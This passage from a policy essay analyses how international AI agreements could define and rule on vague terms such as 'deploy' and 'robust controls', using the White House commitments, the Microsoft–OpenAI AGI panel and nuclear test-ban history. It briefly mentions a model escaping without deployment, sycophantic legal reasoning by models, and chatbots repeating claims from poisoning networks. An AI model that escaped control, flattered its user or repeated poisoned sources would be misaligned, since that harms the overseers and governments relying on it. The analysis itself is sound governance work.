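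The presumption would often be wrong about what a developer had built. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24, and none of them could destroy humanity. Yet a laboratory that repeated the DeepSeek-V3 run without permission would be presumed to want a machine capable of destroying humanity.

This can reasonably be defended, because a developer that knew the limit, could have asked for permission and went ahead in secret has given others grounds for suspicion. MIRI also believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, in which case a false accusation does little harm compared with failing to stop a real attempt. Anyone who thinks that outcome is unlikely will object that the rule could help justify an attack on a country because one of its companies miscounted a training run. Better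 drafting can't resolve this dispute, because it is about the size of the danger.

Better drafting can reduce the harm, though. The presumption contains no procedure for rebutting it, so the agreement could give the accused state a fixed time to produce its logs. It could also let the presumption justify an inspection but require separate evidence of the aim before anyone uses force.

Errors under a presumption favour the verifier, and honest companies with poor records suffer most. A hostile verifier could exploit the presumption by challenging one job after another to learn secrets from the explanations. The inspected party could invent customers and produce plausible paperwork, so someone would still have to check a sample of the explanations.

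### The specimen clause, rewritten

No single instrument suits all four terms. One possible combination would look like this.

| Term | A version inspectors could test | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale training | A run above 10^26 operations, counted by rules in an annex that the parties review every year | Dangerous models that need less computing |
| Capabilities research | Work on an agreed list, plus any computing that the logs can't explain | New kinds of research on neither list |
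| Deploy | Giving access to anyone who is not on a staff list filed in advance | A model that gets out without being offered to anyone |
| Robust controls | Stopping 99% of 1,000 fresh attacks each quarter, with a safe harbour until the next test | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |

Two inspectors could apply most of this test and get the same answer. The last column lists what the test leaves out. Negotiators who want to cover one of those entries can add a general phrase, but doing so will bring back borderline cases.

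### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Researchers have tried to turn loose promises into tests after companies made them. In 2023, 15 AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 excerpts, wrote criteria for each and scored all 16 companies one or zero on every excerpt, which produced 480 scores.

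Their criteria show how much a scorer has to add.

| What the companies promised | What earned the point | Companies that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| To empower trust and safety teams | Identifying such a team, and documents indicating that it has adequate resources or authority | 2 of 16 |
| To work towards sharing information with governments | A sustained channel for non-public information; testimony to the Senate did not count | 2 of 16 |
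| To give attention to a list of risks when testing models with simulated attacks | Covering every area on the list | 2 of 16 |
| To join a forum for developing safety standards | Membership of a forum dedicated to such standards | 16 of 16 |

Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). This is close to a real trial of the two-inspectors test, and the result is not very good, because two people awarding points at random, at the study's average rate of about 53%, would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues name the wording of the commitments as a core source of the disagreement. They refined the criteria as they went and settled the remaining differences by discussion. This produced a single set of scores but doesn't show that another team would have reached the same ones.

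OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The average was 53%.

The security of model weights had the lowest average score, which the paper gives as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has a score of zero in the text but full marks in the results chart. Three yes-or-no judgements about this one company were enough to move the industry average by about six percentage points.

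### Whether a zero means a breach

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A zero therefore did not mean that a company had broken its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company could have protected its model weights very well without saying so, perhaps for security reasons.

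A score of zero may be only weak evidence that a company is breaking its promise. Suppose 80% of companies protect their weights properly, and 30% of those publish enough to prove it. Then 76% of all companies score zero, and almost three-quarters of those are keeping the promise. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever good conduct is common and disclosure is rare.

A zero on public reporting comes closer to showing a breach. The companies had promised to publish the results of tests that simulate attacks. Amazon described such tests for its Nova models but did not publish the results, so it lost the point. But the version of the promise Amazon signed covered only models "overall more powerful" than the leading ones of July 2023, so someone would first have to decide whether Nova met that description.

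High scores need the same caution. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Companies whose products made no audio or images automatically received full marks for watermarking them, which helped raise the average score on that measure to 92%.

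Some companies had published their own readings of the promises. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Both readings are defensible, and the White House had not chosen between them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also suggest that each company report publicly on its progress, for instance six months after signing.

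A new study could now learn more about Anthropic and OpenAI from the frameworks published under SB 53 and from the evaluators inside both companies, if those evaluators were free to share what they see. The White House accord of September 2026 follows only part of the advice, because it has dated milestones but still requires no public report. Five of its six signatories were among the companies scored, and they averaged 71%. These five have again promised to "empower" an internal team, but only Google earned the point for doing so the first time.

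## Deciding disputed cases

A government deciding whether to accuse a rival of violating an agreement may be nearly sure what the rival did but not whether the agreement forbids it. It has more at stake than the two researchers who scored the 2023 White House commitments, who could settle their differences by talking because only a score depended on the answer.

### When better monitoring stops helping

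Suppose an agreement forbids a developer from deploying a model before outside tests are complete. The developer shares the model with a firm it partly owns, and the firm's engineers seem to have used it for six weeks before the tests were complete. The verifier is 90% sure of these facts and 60% sure that "deploy" covers use by a partly owned firm. If the two judgements are independent, the chance of a breach is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 50% to 60%.

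Whether a 54% chance of a breach is enough to act on depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a missed breach does 1 unit of harm and a false accusation does 2, and *p* is the chance of a breach, then the expected harm is 2 × (1 − *p*) from accusing and *p* from staying silent. Accusing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds, or about 67%, so 54% would not be enough.

If the verifier paid for better monitoring and its confidence in the facts rose from 90% to 99%, the chance of a breach would rise only to 59%. Even certainty about the facts would raise it only to 60%, which is still too low. A ruling that "deploy" covers the firm would raise the chance to 90%, and a ruling that it doesn't would reduce it to zero.

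Without perfect monitoring or a ruling, the verifier stays silent, and the expected loss is 0.54. Perfect monitoring doesn't change that figure, because the verifier would stay silent whatever the monitors found. A ruling reduces it to 0.12. There is a 60% chance that the ruling goes against the developer, and the verifier then makes an accusation, which has a 10% chance of being false and a loss of 2 if it is.

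If a verifier is 60% confident of the facts and 90% confident of what the disputed term means, more monitoring would help, but a ruling on the meaning would help little. A verifier should work out whether it is less sure of the facts or the meaning before it asks for more access.

"60% sure" has a less clear meaning when the doubt is about what a word covers than when it is about the facts. In an absolute borderline case, no hidden fact settles whether the word applies, so the figure can only be a forecast of how someone with authority would rule. If nobody has that authority, the verifier can say 60% and the developer 10%, and neither forecast will be tested.

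### Who could rule

Five kinds of body could decide what a disputed term means.

| Ruling body | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | Nobody can claim that an outsider misread their agreement | Either can refuse to agree |
| Consultative commission | Can deal with small misunderstandings early and in private | Usually still needs both sides' consent |
| Auditor | Already knows the facts | The company often pays, and two auditors may rule differently |
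| Expert panel | Understands the technology and can decide by vote | Someone has to choose the members and tell them what to decide |
| Court or regulator | Can bind the parties and give reasons that later cases follow | Slow, and seldom has power over rival states |

A consultative commission is a permanent body in which the parties' experts meet to discuss problems. Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 study by Krass, who thought its whole purpose should be to preserve the agreement by dealing promptly with ambiguities, misunderstandings and technical violations. A commission suits questions that both sides mainly want answered, such as whether a free trial counts as a release. It will work less well if the answer would require one side to switch off a model that earns billions of dollars.

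An auditor has to interpret undefined terms even if no one has given it the authority to. When it classifies a company's borderline project as capabilities research, it decides what that phrase means for that company. If another company's auditor classifies a similar project differently, the two companies are subject to different limits. Publishing short, anonymous summaries of these decisions would let auditors follow each other's interpretations and would show the parties which parts of the agreement need revision.

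Courts and regulators are the natural choice for a dispute under national or EU law. California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "placing on the market" means. Between rival states, a panel with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair is more realistic, although the chair will probably decide every hard case. Before signing, the parties could send candidates for the panel 20 invented cases to see how often the candidates agree with one another. A government that objected to the answers could then ask for clearer wording.

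Deciding what a term means also requires less secret information than establishing what happened. The panel in the example needs to know that the developer owns 40% of the firm and that the firm's engineers used the model for their own products, but it doesn't need to see the model, the code or the customer list. The parties could agree on a one-page statement of facts and submit only that, which would reveal much less than a closer inspection.

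### The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed

Microsoft and OpenAI made an agreement of this kind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

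OpenAI's charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Inspectors could disagree about almost every part of this definition. According to documents reported in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial proxy, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Someone would still have had to judge whether a system had the *ability* to earn that much.

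In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added an independent expert panel to their agreement to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, whatever the panel decided.

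The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the companies had not published a definition of AGI, any criteria or the panel members' names. They may have had a private definition. In February 2026 they said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the panel would apply an existing definition or have to write one.

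Under the announced terms, the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. This made some sense because OpenAI had a reason to declare it too early, since a confirmed declaration would end its payments. In an agreement that limits deployment, the developer has a reason to delay. A developer that would face new duties once it "deployed" a model might never declare that it had, so the verifier must also be able to bring a case.

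The arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies, and says The Verge reached the same conclusion. That seems right at least for the payments, which no longer depend on anything a panel could decide.

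The companies ended the dispute by replacing the undefined term with a date and a sum of money. This works very well when the term only triggers something else, such as the end of a payment. It is much less useful in a safety agreement. The parties could replace "until the model has robust controls" with "until March 1", but the model might still lack robust controls on that date.

### The rules for reading a treaty

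A body that rules on a treaty can apply international law's standard rules of interpretation, which are set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A commentary on the convention, *Article 31 General rule of interpretation*, observes that no legal text is free of doubt and that applying a rule always involves interpreting it. For example, an inspector who ticks a box marked "not deployed" is interpreting the word "deployed".

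The opening articles in *Vienna Convention on law of treaties* (2010) limit the convention to written agreements between states that international law governs. That excludes the White House accord, the spoken understanding between Trump and Xi, and contracts between companies. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for AI agents that obey treaties, explains that the convention's rules for interpreting treaties are also customary law, which binds states that never joined. The United States signed the convention but didn't ratify it, and its State Department still treats it as a statement of existing law.

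Under Article 31, which Villiger (2009), in *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, reproduces, an interpreter reads a treaty "in good faith", giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. If the agreement in the example were a treaty, a panel could work through the partly owned firm like this:

1. Ordinary meaning. To deploy something is to put it to use, and the firm's engineers used the model. This slightly favours the verifier.
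2. Context, which includes the preamble, the annexes and related agreements. If another article refers to "deployment to the public", the drafters knew how to limit the word when they wanted to, so "deploy" alone is probably wider.
3. Object and purpose. If the preamble says that the aim is to keep untested models away from outside systems, the firm's six weeks of use is the kind of thing the treaty was meant to prevent.
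4. Later agreements and practice. If both states have reported use by partly owned firms as deployment for two years, that is strong evidence of what they mean by it.
5. Other rules of international law that apply between the parties.

The panel can then turn to the drafting history and the circumstances in which the states made the treaty. Under *Article 32 Supplementary means of interpretation*, it may use these to confirm its reading, or to determine the meaning if the first five steps leave the term ambiguous or obscure, or produce a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. If an early draft covered "affiliated firms" and the negotiators deleted those words, the developer's case becomes much stronger.

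The rules of treaty interpretation determine which evidence counts, but not how much weight each kind gets. A panel could reasonably conclude that the treaty's purpose favours the verifier and its drafting history favours the developer. The rules also help more when a term is ambiguous than when it is vague. A panel can often use them to choose between two meanings of "deploy", but it is unlikely to derive a number from "large-scale" if the negotiators never had one in mind.

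Since practice counts as evidence of what a term means, a government that rejects its rival's reading should object when the rival acts on it. If the government says nothing for several years, the rival can argue that both sides had accepted that reading. Declaring readings in advance would help for the same reason.

### Could an AI system do the reading?

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would compare possible readings of the treaty, estimate the chance that the action is a breach, and refuse if that chance exceeded an acceptable level of legal risk. An agent told to open accounts for the partly owned firm might put the chance at 60% and refuse. The treaty could set the acceptable level. At 10%, agents would refuse most borderline actions, while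 at 70% they would carry out many of them.

This would mainly prevent disputes. The agent's reading would guide its own conduct but wouldn't bind anyone else, so a ruling body would still have to decide the cases that arose. That body might be tempted to use similar systems, and the evidence on their skill is mixed. In the 2025 Jessup competition, where students argue invented cases in international law, anonymously submitted AI-written arguments got average to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect. The judges found them well organised but weak in substantive analysis. Later models are probably better at this, but higher scores wouldn't remove the following difficulties.

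A model may be sycophantic, telling its user what the user wants to hear. In a treaty dispute, each government's system could produce a polished argument for that government's position. The problem is only partly technical. A neutral judge looks for the best reading of a text, while a state's lawyers look for a defensible one that favours their client. According to the paper, states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests entirely.

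The reasons a model gives may also differ from how it reached its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe the method for identifying customary international law and gave plausible answers. Further questioning showed that the models had instead done a general literature search, which included unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit groups. A losing government would have good grounds to reject a ruling made that way, even if the answer were right.

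A state could also corrupt the system's sources by publishing large amounts of invented evidence about how countries have applied a treaty. A pro-Russian network of websites has produced as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models, and later tests found that leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. The parties could reduce this risk by restricting the system to an authenticated set of records.

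None of this helps much if the term is truly indeterminate. The paper suggests that states could write far longer and more detailed treaties, because AI agents can read them quickly, but notes that longer texts can contain more contradictions. It also advises human judges not to delegate interpretation to AI models for now. A more modest use of the models would be to ask several of them the same question in 100 different wordings. If the answers split 60 to 40, the case is probably borderline and worth referring to a human panel. If all 100 agree, that is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistake.

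### How much certainty is enough

The 67% threshold in the example came from an assumption about costs that governments will dispute. Such a disagreement can hold up a treaty, as happened in the long effort to ban nuclear tests.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some tremors would need on-site inspection. Daley recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks.

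Neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a seismologist. If there were 20 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random, three inspections would have a 15% chance of finding the test and seven would have a 35% chance. If four were secret tests, three inspections would have a 51% chance of finding at least one and seven would have an 85% chance. A scientist can calculate these figures but can't say whether a 15% chance is enough to deter a superpower, or whether the extra 20 percentage points are worth four more visits by foreign inspectors.

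Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that technical evidence limits the plausible range, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. They can also exploit real uncertainty. For example, a country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters emphasised the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught.

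The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't define a nuclear explosion, which added a dispute about what counts as one. During the negotiations, the nuclear powers first wanted to keep the right to conduct experiments ranging from the equivalent of a few pounds of TNT to many tons, but they later accepted a ban at any size. The United States reads the treaty as a "zero-yield" ban, which forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but allows experiments with nuclear material that stop short of one.

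In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping its nuclear testing moratorium to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot reliably detect an experiment equal to a few pounds of TNT, so the facts were in doubt. Some American critics also argued that Russia had never accepted the zero-yield reading of the treaty, while the treaty's supporters replied that the negotiating record showed it had. Better sensors could help establish whether Russia had conducted such tests, but not which reading it had accepted. Nobody can demand the on-site inspections the treaty provides for, because it has never entered into force.

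Daley asks how large an undeclared training run an AI agreement's inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. Opponents of an agreement can call it unverifiable by describing one more way to evade it. Daley proposes that a jointly trusted panel test such claims under conditions agreed beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent replication, and publish how uncertain the results are. The panel could also rule on borderline examples of "deployment" before opponents use them to attack the agreement.

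The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in some important ways. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, whereas a lead in AI might give one side a lasting monopoly. A state that expects to win such a monopoly has little reason to accept any standard of verification. Scientists also spent two decades developing and testing the methods later used in the 1996 treaty's monitoring system, and AI will not stay the same for that long.

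Late detection matters more for AI agreements than for nuclear ones. A country that secretly tests one bomb still has to build an arsenal, which gives other countries time to respond, but a secretly trained model is ready to use as soon as the training run ends. If a disputed run takes two months and a ruling takes six, the ruling will come after the model is ready to use.

### What to do before anyone has ruled

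A verifier that isn't sure enough to accuse anyone can still respond. Baker and colleagues list five steps for ambiguous findings, each more costly or confrontational than the last. Most of these steps address only doubt about the facts.

| Response | Doubt about the facts | Doubt about the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | May resolve it | May resolve it, if the verifier accepts the other side's reading |
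| Focused investigation | Usually reduces it | No effect |
| More intrusive checks | Usually reduce it | No effect |
| Precautionary pause | No effect, but stops suspect work at declared sites | No effect, but gives time for a ruling |
| Partial penalty | No effect, but discourages repetition | No effect, and may punish an honest misreading |

In a focused investigation, the verifier examines the site, team or activity in question more closely than would be practical everywhere, for example by checking more chips and interviewing more staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it re-establishes the full inventory of a nuclear facility. The burden of an investigation is partly useful, because it gives the inspected party a reason to keep good records and avoid another one.

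More intrusive checks reveal more than the agreement normally allows. A test that usually reports only "pass" or "fail" might report a few pages of results. People might then read declarations that only a program had examined before, starting with the inspected party's own employees. If necessary, the verifier would finally read the code. In the case of the partly owned firm, these checks would raise the estimated chance of a breach from 54% to 60% at most, so the developer would have exposed its secrets without a useful result.

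Partial penalties are meant for a party whose many small, ambiguous violations add up to a serious one. The verifier applies part of the normal penalty, or applies all of it some of the time. This makes sense when the doubt is about facts. If a party is caught in ten separate incidents, each with a 54% chance of being a breach, there is a more than 99.9% chance that at least one was a breach.

That reasoning fails when all ten incidents depend on the same disputed word. If "deploy" doesn't cover partly owned firms, none of the ten was a breach, however well the verifier has documented them. The chance that at least one was a breach can't exceed 60%, the chance that the word covers such firms. Repeated incidents of this kind are a reason to get a ruling quickly, but a penalty would mostly punish the party for a reading that might turn out to be correct.

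A party could block the resolution of a dispute by refusing to answer questions or appear before the ruling body. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make non-cooperation a breach in itself. This rule is useful when key terms are undefined because inspectors can easily agree on whether a party replied by the deadline.

The hardest decision is what the developer may do while it waits for a ruling. If it may continue the disputed activity, a long delay benefits it as much as winning would, but if it must stop, a rival can seriously harm it with a weak complaint. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, pausing 40,000 chips for 30 days wastes about $58 million of computing. The parties could limit pauses to the disputed activity, require a ruling within 30 days, and require a government that demands a pause to pay for the idle chips if it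 loses the case.
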